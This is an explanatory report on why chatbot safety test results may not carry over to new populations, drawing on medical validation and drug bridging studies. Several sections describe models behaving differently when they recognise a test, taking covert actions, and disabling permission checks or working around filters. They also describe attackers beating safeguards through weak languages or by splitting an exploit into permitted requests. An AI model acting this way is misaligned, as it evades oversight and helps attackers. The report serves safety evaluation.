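The people without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one. They were better at naming relevant conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the people without a chatbot would have done so.

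In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, because many users left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more later in only seven of those. Many users who saw a relevant condition failed to choose it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, a third of them correct, and users' final lists were hardly more accurate (39%). Small differences in wording could also change the chatbot's advice. Two users described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

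Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, predicted these results. Chatbots sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which people using them scored below 20%. The simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, did better than real people, and their performance in a scenario was a poor predictor of how well people did. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

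Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and the chatbots people use now are much better at medicine. Tests on written cases can't show whether people now get more out of chatbots, but these tests do suggest that the user's circumstances still matter. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that six newer models judged urgency correctly in 84.7% of naturally worded cases that included objective data, but in only 72.6% of those with symptoms alone. In the cases with little information, the models' errors shifted towards underestimating urgency. People who can't easily get a blood test or measure their blood pressure at home may therefore get worse advice than those who can.

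The result also depends on what the comparison group can use instead of the chatbot. Bean's participants could have looked up their symptoms on a good public website in their own language. For people with no such website and no doctor nearby, the same chatbot might be a clear improvement, even if it gave the same answers and they made the same mistakes as the British participants.

### How much people rely on the answer

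Bean's participants often failed to use correct suggestions, but people can also accept wrong ones, perhaps more readily in some languages than in others. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) first had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of several languages and indicate their confidence. For each of French, German and Japanese, they then recruited 45 bilingual people who also spoke English. These participants saw hard geography questions with only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

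Multiplying the share of confident answers that are wrong by the share of confident answers that people rely on gives an estimate of how often a person would accept a confident mistake. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Confident answers that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
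| Estimated share wrong and relied on | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Japanese speakers face the greatest risk when reliance is included, but a tester who graded only the answers would conclude that French speakers do. GPT-4o hedged most of its Japanese answers, but participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Hedging is normal politeness in Japanese, so readers probably take it less seriously as a sign of doubt. The same people answered in both languages, so the difference can't come from Japanese speakers being more trusting in general.

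The estimate is rough because its two parts come from different questions and it assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. People in the experiment couldn't tell the difference because they never saw the answer itself. Someone who reads a full answer about their own money or health has more information for judging it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, reviews earlier experiments. In one, people who talked to an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships, but in another, few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

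### Teenagers and people in crisis

Nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults use AI for mental health advice, according to a survey cited in *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *SAFE-Teen* tested how 18 current chatbots respond to users aged 13 to 17. Twelve American clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 scenarios on topics such as self-harm, medication and attachment to the chatbot. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges. Versions of a scenario differed in how much the teenager told the chatbot, whether they accepted help, and whether they argued when the chatbot refused something. Another model checked the chatbot's replies against 22 safety criteria.

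Each chatbot went through the scenarios twice, once without instructions and once with instructions that said the user was a teenager and described how to keep teenagers safe. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the instructions and 24.9% with them. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate without the instructions (14.0%), but Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest with them (7.5%).

As in Kempermann's second experiment, telling the chatbots about the user helped with some problems more than others. Failures that involved encouraging emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But when a teenager only hinted at suicidal thoughts, the chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time whether or not they were told the user's age, so this information evidently didn't help them recognise the risk.

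The results also depended on how the teenager behaved. When the teenager argued with a refusal, failures that involved diagnosing a mental health condition rose by 11.8 percentage points without the instructions and 9.9 points with them. The reasoning saved by some chatbots sometimes identifies a risk but rules out suggesting help because the teenager had already declined it. Many adults would want a chatbot to respect that decision, but the clinicians' criteria count doing so as a failure when the user is a 14-year-old at risk.

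The failure rates look worse than those of a typical conversation because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine versions. In the direct comparison of versions without the instructions, the failure rate was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it. The LLM judge agreed only moderately with clinicians about the replies to which a criterion applied. Most importantly, no real teenagers took part. Clinicians found the simulated teenagers realistic, but Bean's simulated patients poorly predicted what real people did.

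*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), a test of adults' psychiatric emergencies, reports that chatbots assigned the correct level of urgency to only 53% of 112 written cases, but underestimated the urgency of just 5.5% of the emergencies. The 5.5% figure could easily be too reassuring, because the cases put everything into a single message, and a person in crisis may reveal the important facts late, indirectly or not at all.

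Researchers have also studied real users who developed delusions while talking to chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the conversations of 19 people who came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. *DelusionEval* (2026) turns the transcripts of 18 such users into a test in which chatbots continue 677 conversation histories. Current chatbots still showed behaviours associated with these delusions. A short test with newly written prompts would probably miss this, because the problem develops over many messages.

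These users volunteered because something had gone wrong, so their conversations can't show how often that happens. They also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors did not consider the chatbot the main cause of the illness, although it had confirmed the patient's delusions. To estimate a harm rate, researchers would need to follow a large group of users and compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

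### Which users a misuse test covers

When someone uses a chatbot to harm other people, the danger also depends on who is asking. The same explanation of a laboratory technique may be useless to a beginner, unnecessary for a specialist and exactly what a third person was missing. Testers therefore measure uplift, which is how much a system improves a person's performance over what they could do without it:

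$$u_g = P(\text{success} \mid g, \text{with the system}) - P(\text{success} \mid g, \text{without it})$$

The group $g$ is part of the definition, so a result for one group is not automatically a result for another.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave half of them internet access and the other half internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

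So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although that difference could be due to chance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

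The result covers a narrow group of users, who lived around Boston, spoke English, and were mostly undergraduates. They were paid by the hour, received four hours of training in how to use language models, and could use the models only during sessions. The laboratory was already equipped, so the trial did not test whether they could have set one up. Many used the models in a limited way, and 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not notice when a model is wrong or know what to ask next. They found no sign that earlier experience with biology changed the effect, but they could test this only for growing cells, and nearly all the participants were beginners.

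The result is also specific to the models tested, which date from mid-2025 and are much weaker than today's. They ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so the trial measured what the models could contribute if they answered freely. A user of the public product might have got less help. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

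Novices gained far more from models of the same generation when the tasks were done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. As in Bean's study, the models often did better alone than with a novice. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

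So the same kind of beginner can gain a lot in desk work and little in laboratory work. Someone who has the manual skills but lacks the theory might gain much more in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The invented figures below show how a trial could miss these experts.

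| | Success without the system | Success with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Scientist from a neighbouring field | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Specialist | 90% | 92% | 2 points |

A trial with only beginners and specialists would find almost no uplift, even though the system more than doubles the success rate of people with intermediate skill. How researchers express uplift also matters. Beginners' success rate rises by only one percentage point, which sounds alarming when reported as a doubling. Specialists' success rate barely changes because it is already high.

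Populations can also differ in what they would use instead of the system. Hong's control group had the internet but no language models. Today, someone who can't get help from one chatbot can turn to another, so a new model may add little to what they could already do. It would add more for someone whose only alternative is a library.

Testers can at least state whom they mean by a novice, so that readers know which people a result covers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The researchers set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for participants. They invited more than 7,000 people, checked the coursework and degrees of more than 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 teams.

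### How an average hides a small group

The overall harm rate weights each group by its share of interactions, so a small group has little influence on it. Suppose a company updates its chatbot, and the harm rate falls from 0.50% to 0.40% for most users but rises from 2% to 8% for a vulnerable group that accounts for 1% of interactions.

| | Most users (99%) | Vulnerable group (1%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
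| Before the update | 0.50% | 2% | 0.515% |
| After the update | 0.40% | 8% | 0.476% |

The overall rate improves even though the vulnerable group now comes to harm four times as often. The company would release the update even if it measured the overall rate perfectly. In general, if the overall rate is $R$, a group that accounts for a share $s$ of interactions can have a harm rate as high as $R / s$. With an overall rate of 0.5%, a group that accounts for 1% of interactions could have a rate of 50%.

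Average scores can also hide low ratings for vulnerable users. If 5% of users are highly vulnerable and get advice that rates 3 out of 7, while everyone else gets advice that rates 5, the average is 4.9. Kempermann and colleagues point out that a judge that isn't given a user's profile makes a similar mistake within a single rating, because it assumes an average user.

An average is even less informative for misuse, because one capable person can do enormous damage. In the invented example above, the average uplift in a trial with 98 beginners and two scientists from a neighbouring field would be about 1.6 points, nearly the same as for beginners alone.

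Reporting results separately for each group would solve the problem if testers knew who belonged to which group. They can sort users by language or country fairly easily, but a chatbot's records often don't show who is 14, in debt or recovering from anorexia.

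## Where the comparison with prediction models breaks down

Hospital prediction models often do worse in new places, but this casts doubt on chatbot safety results only if similar causes affect both. Some of the causes clearly differ. Some chatbot users try to trick the model, for example, which patients with sepsis don't do, and people disagree about what is offensive far more than doctors disagree about who has sepsis.

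### Fitting a model and measuring one

Developers choose a prediction model's settings to keep errors small on patients from its source population, so it will usually do somewhat worse on others. In the schizophrenia trials, two thirds of the drop in accuracy had already occurred on new patients from the same trial. A safety evaluation only measures a system, so if nobody used the test prompts to build the chatbot, the result is not biased in the chatbot's favor in this way.

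In practice, developers use tests to build and choose their systems, and choosing alone can bias a result. Suppose ten versions of a chatbot all respond harmfully to 2% of requests. The company tests each version on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and releases the one with the lowest measured rate. That rate will be about 1.35% on average, by chance alone.

Training on known tests can have a larger effect. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested filters meant to block harmful requests. The best filter overall correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of newly written ones. Many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as business or research tasks, so they may also have been harder.

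A chatbot can also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test, whereas a sepsis model gives the same record the same score whether or not anyone is studying it. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it which were tests. It classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests were usually recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question. GPT-5.2 also took two groups of alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming. It mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 1.2% of cases in one group and 26.8% in the other, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

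Recognising a test doesn't always make a model safer. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% when warned that a grader would assess the response. But they complied less often still (12.2%) when told that the situation was real. The paper describes test results as an optimistic upper bound on safety, but these averages alone don't support that.

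Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in its safety tests as in ordinary use, except in the jailbreak tests.

The difference between fitting a model and measuring one is smaller than it seems. If a company keeps adjusting a chatbot until it passes an English test, the chatbot is partly fitted to that test's prompts and language, and it will probably do somewhat worse on other prompts and in other languages.

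### Whether a gap is an error or a disagreement

Whether a sepsis model has missed a case does not depend on local opinion. But if Indian raters object to a joke that American raters accept, neither group is necessarily wrong. A higher measured harm rate in India could therefore mean that the chatbot behaves worse there, or that Indian raters apply a stricter standard to the same behaviour.

In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, the model refused to name a dose for injecting a drug, then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades this test strictly and counted many such responses as harmful because of the practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Other standards could easily differ, since health services in some countries give drug users similar advice, while other countries forbid it. A company has to choose a standard before it can say whether its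 result holds for another population.

Universalists want one standard for everyone. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, propose human rights as that standard. They worry that engineers, who mostly work in the West, will otherwise build their own values into products for the whole world without any debate. Iason Gabriel, one of the co-authors, had explained in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) how people with different beliefs could accept such a standard for different reasons. Some support human rights because they consider life sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights promote welfare.

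Some critics say that human rights leave out collective goods, the fair distribution of wealth, and animals. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that other things matter too, and claim only that respect for human rights is necessary for ethical AI, not sufficient. Other critics call human rights a Western creation that powerful states use against weaker ones. The researchers agree that this has happened, but point out that the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of 1948 had members from China, Chile, Lebanon and India, and that anti-colonial movements have used human rights too.

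Cultural relativism is a harder objection, because one society may permit what another considers a violation. The paper responds with a more modest claim, "relative universality", which it takes from the political scientist Jack Donnelly. On this view, human rights provide a minimum that people in most cultures recognise, and communities can build their own standards on top of it.

Pluralists doubt that people agree enough on values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that nobody can assume a global consensus, since some traditions explicitly put collective stability or the authority of institutions above other values. When values conflict outright, any design favours one side. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that people's basic values sometimes can't be reconciled. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) applies the pluralist view in a safety test with text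 and images. Its correct answers come from annotators who share the relevant culture, so the same response can pass in one place and fail in another.

Universalists allow local additions, and few pluralists would call torture a matter of custom, so the two sides disagree about the norms in between. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to sort 3,323 norms into universal ones, such as the ban on torture, and culture-specific ones, such as the Chinese rule against sticking chopsticks upright in rice. They then tested whether 21 language models could tell the difference.

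The models made opposite mistakes depending on how the question was asked. When asked to label each norm, GPT-4.1 called 70% of the universal ones culture-specific. When asked about one country at a time, Llama 4 Maverick linked 33% of the specific norms to at least one wrong country. Some of the links counted as wrong may be right, though, because neighbouring countries share customs. The chopstick rule, for instance, also applies in Japan.

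*ScopeBench* also leaves out many of the norms that universalists and pluralists would argue about. The researchers kept a norm only if at least two of three annotators confirmed its label, which removed 1,022 of the 4,345 candidates. About two thirds of the universal norms came from existing safety and ethics benchmarks, and only 18% from human rights documents, so the universal list partly reflects what earlier benchmark authors considered important.

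Medicine involves similar choices. Epic and outside researchers used different labels for sepsis, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a treatment that raises three-year survival from 40% to 65%. Whether the treatment is "superior" depends on more than survival, because patients may also care about side effects, cost and access.

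Researchers who disagree about how to define sepsis can apply one definition to all the records and see whether the gap in their results disappears. Safety testers can also apply one standard everywhere, but they will then know only whether the chatbot behaves differently in India, not whether Indians find its behaviour acceptable.

### Attackers choose where to attack

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can choose the language, product and invented identity for which a chatbot's safeguards are weakest, whereas patients don't choose a hospital to defeat its prediction model. An American attacker who speaks only English can use a translation program to send a request in Zulu and read the answer.

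Let $w_\ell$ be the share of harmful requests that people normally send in language $\ell$, and $r_\ell$ the share of those requests that succeed. The average success rate and the rate available to a well-informed attacker are

$$\bar r = \sum_\ell w_\ell\, r_\ell \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_{\max} = \max_\ell r_\ell$$

Suppose 99% of harmful requests are in English and 1% are in Zulu, and that attacks succeed 1% of the time in English and 50% of the time in Zulu. The average success rate is about 1.5%, but an attacker who knows about the weakness can succeed half the time. Attackers who don't know which language is weakest can try several. If a request has a 3% chance of success in each of 20 languages, and the results are independent, the chance that it works in at least one is 46%. The real chance is probably lower, because a request that fails in one language is more likely to fail in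 others.

The victims may also live far from the attacker. A criminal anywhere in the world can use a chatbot to attack a Kenyan bank, so a low rate of misuse among Kenyan users doesn't protect Kenyans. The population with the weakest safeguards determines everyone's risk from misuse, so a company that averages results over populations, or reports only the result for its main market, will underestimate that risk.

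The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry association, similarly suggests that tests for the most dangerous kinds of misuse be run fully in a few priority languages and less thoroughly in others. Tests for jailbreaks should cover more languages than ordinary use would justify, because attackers can use any of them. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Even testing every language separately would miss some attacks, since attackers can mix languages in one message or write one language in another's script.

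Attackers can also combine systems. Anthropic hired the company Trajectory Labs to try to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). The testers got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in about 74 hours. But in four sessions, they split the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow and finished the exploit with the help of a less capable model. A test that grades each response separately could have found nothing wrong. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results on their own, so Fable 5.1 may have added little in these cases.

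Spammers and credit card fraudsters also change their methods to get past the models that detect them, so a spam filter is a better comparison for misuse than a sepsis model.

The worst case matters much less when users don't intend harm. A teenager in crisis writes to a chatbot in whatever language comes naturally and doesn't look for the one where its safeguards are weakest, so the right measure for this kind of harm is the rate of unsafe answers in each group. Even for misuse, the language with the weakest safeguards is dangerous only if the chatbot's answers in it are useful. For example, an attacker gains little from garbled instructions in Zulu, even if the chatbot rarely refuses to give them.

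### Populations that overlap and change

A hospital has a list of its patients, but it is often unclear which population a chatbot user belongs to. A woman in Nairobi may write to a chatbot in English at work and in Swahili at home, and sometimes mix the two in one message. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a question in Spanish may come from a Spanish doctor, an Argentine patient or a health worker in a Mexican village. They share a language, but clinical practices and resources differ between their settings.

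Nationality is not a much better guide to culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises tests that give each country a single culture, because this hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. One test even gives Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand the same label.

Saakyan and colleagues faced this problem when they sorted raters into cultural zones. A rater may have been born in one country, live in another and hold a passport from a third. The researchers preferred country of birth or longest residence, since recent migrants may not have adopted the values of their new country. They trusted nationality less, partly because people with two passports may give crowd-work websites the one that earns them higher pay.

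A chatbot often doesn't know where a user lives, but its answers can change considerably if the user mentions it. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared the values in three models' answers with survey data from different countries. The country a user named had a large effect on all three models' answers. The language of the prompt mattered less, though Claude's answers became somewhat more collectivist in the local language. Two Kenyans with the same background may therefore get different answers because only one mentions Kenya. If testers translate a prompt without adding a country, the result represents only users who don't mention theirs.

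Populations also change while a product is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was deployed than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the system prompt during that time may explain some of the variation.

Hospital populations also overlap and change, since patients move between hospitals and the mix of illnesses is different in winter. The formula for the harm rate doesn't require populations to be separate or uniform. "Everyone who uses this product in Kenya next month" is a valid target population, even if its members mix languages and disagree about what is offensive. But it would be a mistake to treat Kenyans as a single kind of user. In the safety ratings that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, most of the variation in strictness was between people from the same part of the world.

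### What a general model carries over

A hospital prediction model learns from the records of particular hospitals, whereas a chatbot learns from text written by people in most of the world. So few populations are completely new to the chatbot, and safety training in one language might also work in others.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this with versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused most harmful requests. They trained one copy to refuse with 2,889 English examples, and another with that many examples in each of 12 European languages. These are the shares of harmful requests that drew a harmful response from the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters:

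| | English | Spanish | Slovak | Slovenian | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1% | 76.2% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 67.9% |
| After training in English | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 13.5% | 19.8% | 5.1% |
| After training in all 12 languages | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Training the model only on English examples almost eliminated harmful responses in Spanish and removed nearly three quarters of those in Slovenian. A fifth of the Slovenian requests still drew harmful responses, but a company that tested this model only in English would have seen a nearly perfect result. Training in all 12 languages worked better, perhaps partly because it used 12 times as many examples.

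A larger model doesn't necessarily carry over more of what it learns to other languages. After English training, the 8-billion-parameter version responded harmfully to only 2.1% of the Slovenian requests. Safety training may also transfer more easily to European languages than to others. Oppong and colleagues found little sign that English refusal training carried over to African languages. They object that earlier studies with encouraging results used literal translations and languages with moderate or large amounts of training text.

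A prediction model usually works best where its developers built it, but a language model trained on text from many countries may suit none of them especially well. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three language models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, and none of the models was closest to the population associated with its own country. The Polish model Bielik was closer to Chinese respondents than to Slovaks, who stood in for Central Europeans. A developer therefore can't assume that its chatbot fits its home market best.

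Language models also underestimate how much everyday norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates with survey data from 54 societies. Asking in the local language restored 22% to 69% of the missing variation. But in a closer check on four societies, the added variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. A chatbot with this weakness may give Japanese and Kenyan users much the same advice about manners, even if it was trained on plenty of text from both countries.

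### Results that depend little on ordinary users

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a system can do with good tools and skilled prompting, rather than how it behaves in ordinary use. Their results therefore depend little on what Kenyans usually ask or what they find offensive.

In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an automated attacker can send up to 400 requests to a model with safeguards. The attacker has a goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, and a program checks whether it succeeded. The result depends on the attacker's skill, the number of attempts and the safeguards. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 blocks more requests about cybersecurity and biology, so a test of Mythos 5.1 can reveal abilities that most users of Fable 5.1 can't access.

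Differences between populations still matter here in some ways. The Frontier Model Forum warns that English tests may underestimate what a model can do, because some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages. The same answer can also be more dangerous in a country that doesn't control access to biological materials. If testers find nothing, that result is limited by their skill and time. A government's hackers might achieve more in a year than Trajectory Labs could in the 74 hours it spent on Fable 5.1.

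For tests of deceptive behaviour, differences between tests and real use are a bigger worry than differences between countries. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models take fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentions that they are being tested, and more when researchers remove such reasoning. A reassuring result might therefore be wrong for users in every country.

Monitoring real use avoids this problem, but the results may again depend on whose use is monitored. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or disabled permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Those responses came from use inside the company, where people probably give the model different tasks than the public does.

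Tests of bias are at the other extreme, because they depend heavily on local knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum describes an exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got language models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. Tests of advice are the most similar to hospital validation, because most users want good advice, their circumstances affect the outcome, and researchers can often check whether the advice was right.

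| Type of test | What carries over from prediction models | What doesn't carry over | Where testers should look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content refusal | Results change with the language and the mix of requests | One agreed definition of harm; users who don't try to defeat the system | For accidental harm, the target users; for misuse, the weakest language |
| Advice quality | Almost everything, including the effect of users' circumstances | Little, apart from differences in local laws and guidelines | The target users, especially vulnerable groups |
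| Bias | Results depend on which groups the test includes | Agreement on what counts as an error | People from the groups that the responses describe |
| Misuse uplift | Results depend on who takes part in the trial | Averages as a measure of risk | The people whom the system would help most to do serious harm |
| Dangerous capability | Developers can fit a system to known tests | Dependence on ordinary users | The system with the best available tools and prompts |
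| Deceptive behaviour | Conditions differ between the test and real use | A system that can't recognise a test | Realistic tasks and records of actual use |

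## How to check a result for a new population

A company can support a claim about a new population without repeating every test in that population. It has to say exactly what it claims and about whom, work out why the old result might not hold, collect local evidence on those points, and keep checking after release. Medicine has two ways of doing this, one for prediction tools and one for drugs.

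### Local validation and bridging studies

In local validation, a hospital tests a prediction tool on its own patients before relying on it. Staff can have the tool score patients without sending alerts, then compare the scores with the patients' outcomes and choose an alert threshold. Wong and colleagues recommend local validation for every hospital that installs the Epic sepsis model, but note that health systems commonly adopt these tools without it.

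A local study can also reveal problems that changing the threshold won't fix. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. About 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan met the criteria for sepsis during that period, so the model could not warn of them.

OpenAI's method of replaying recorded conversations through an unreleased model is similar to a silent run. But unlike a hospital, which later finds out which patients had sepsis, a chatbot company rarely finds out who followed bad advice. The company also needs users in the new population before it has any of their conversations to replay.

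A *bridging study* is a small trial that helps regulators decide whether they can rely on a large one done elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), known as ICH guideline E5, describes how this works for the European Union, Japan and the United States. Regulators used to ask drug companies to repeat all or much of their foreign research on local patients, which wasted money and delayed treatments. Under E5, they first check whether the foreign trials meet local standards. If so, they should ask only for the extra data they need to judge whether the results apply to their own population. The agency still lists this version as current.

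How much extra data they need depends partly on how sensitive the drug is to "ethnic factors", which include diet, medical practice and language as well as genes. A drug is more likely to be sensitive if a small change in dose has a large effect, if the range of useful doses is narrow, or if the body breaks it down with an enzyme that varies genetically. It is less likely to be sensitive if it acts only where it is applied, or if the body hardly breaks it down. No single property is decisive, and E5 leaves the decision to judgement.

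If the drug is insensitive and medical practice is similar in both regions, regulators may not need a bridging study. If the drug is sensitive and the populations differ, but the type of drug is familiar and medical practice is similar, a short study of a measure such as blood pressure may be enough. Regulators usually need a controlled clinical trial if medical practice differs, the type of drug is new to the region, or there are doubts about the dose.

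If the study shows that the drug works similarly in the new region, the foreign results apply there too. If the drug works equally well and safely at a different dose, regulators can often accept the foreign results with that dose. If the study is too small to show how common side effects are, the company may have to collect more safety data. If it fails to confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company has to run further trials.

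### Judging how sensitive an AI result is

Nobody seems to have proposed an equivalent of E5 for AI. Gaikwad comes closest, drawing on another episode from drug regulation. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early trials, so evidence on doses and side effects came mostly from men. In 1993 the agency began to expect studies of sex differences as standard. Gaikwad wants a similar rule requiring publishers of safety benchmarks to state which languages, jurisdictions and settings a test does and does not represent. A company in Kenya could learn from such a statement that a test doesn't cover its users, but not how much more testing it needs.

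Some of the properties in E5 have plausible counterparts in AI:

| A drug is more sensitive if | An AI safety result may be more sensitive if |
|---|---|
| A small change in dose has a large effect | A small change in wording often changes the response |
| The range of useful doses is narrow | The measured rate is close to the limit |
| One enzyme that varies between people breaks it down | One safeguard, trained mostly in English, prevents the harm |
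| Patients often take it with other drugs | The harm depends on the user's health, money or other circumstances |
| People are likely to misuse it | Attackers have a reason to look for weak spots |

By this list, the refusal rate of a chatbot trained mostly in English is very sensitive. A test of whether a model with the best available tools can exploit known software flaws is much less sensitive. Pharmacologists know from long experience that genetic differences in enzymes matter, but nobody has checked whether the properties in the right-hand column predict which AI results transfer. A company may also update its chatbot every few weeks, whereas a drug stays the same for decades, so a bridging test of the old version is only weak evidence about the new one.

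### Stating the claim

Suppose a company has tested a health chatbot in English and found that 1% of its responses are harmful. It now wants to offer the chatbot to Swahili speakers in Kenya. To test whether it is safe there, the company needs a more specific claim than "the chatbot is safe in Kenya". For example, it could test the claim that, over the next three months, at most 2% of the chatbot's responses to health questions asked in Swahili by adults in Kenya will be harmful, as judged by Kenyan clinicians using the national treatment guidelines.

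This version specifies the users, the period, the kind of request, the standard and the people who apply it. It also allows the rate to be up to one percentage point higher than in English. The company has to choose that margin before testing, or it will be tempted to choose one that the result meets. The claim doesn't cover teenagers or Kenyans who write in English, so the company has to test those groups separately or say that it hasn't.

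The company can then go through each part of the harm rate and ask how it might differ.

| Part | Question | Cheapest useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of requests ($P_p$) | What do Kenyans ask, and how do they word it? | Records from this chatbot or a similar local service |
| System behaviour ($\pi$) | Is it the same product, with the same filters? | A list of local changes, and a retest if there are any |
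| Harm from a given exchange ($h_p$) | Which answers are dangerous in Kenya, and for whom? | Kenyan clinicians, laws and guidelines |
| The judge ($J$) | Does it recognise harmful answers in Swahili? | A comparison with Kenyan reviewers |

If records show that Kenyans' questions are more often about malaria and less often about diets than the test questions were, the company can reweight the English results to match. This takes little work, and if the reweighted rate is above 2%, the company can skip the local test. If the rate is below 2%, the company still has to check the other three parts, which reweighting can't correct.

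### A test written and graded locally

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small local test in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. The researchers wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa. One described a child with malaria who can't drink, and another described a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months and wants to stop treatment. Two Hausa speakers scored 128 answers from six models against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. A correct answer got 2 points, a vague one 1, a wrong or unintelligible one 0, and a harmful one −1.

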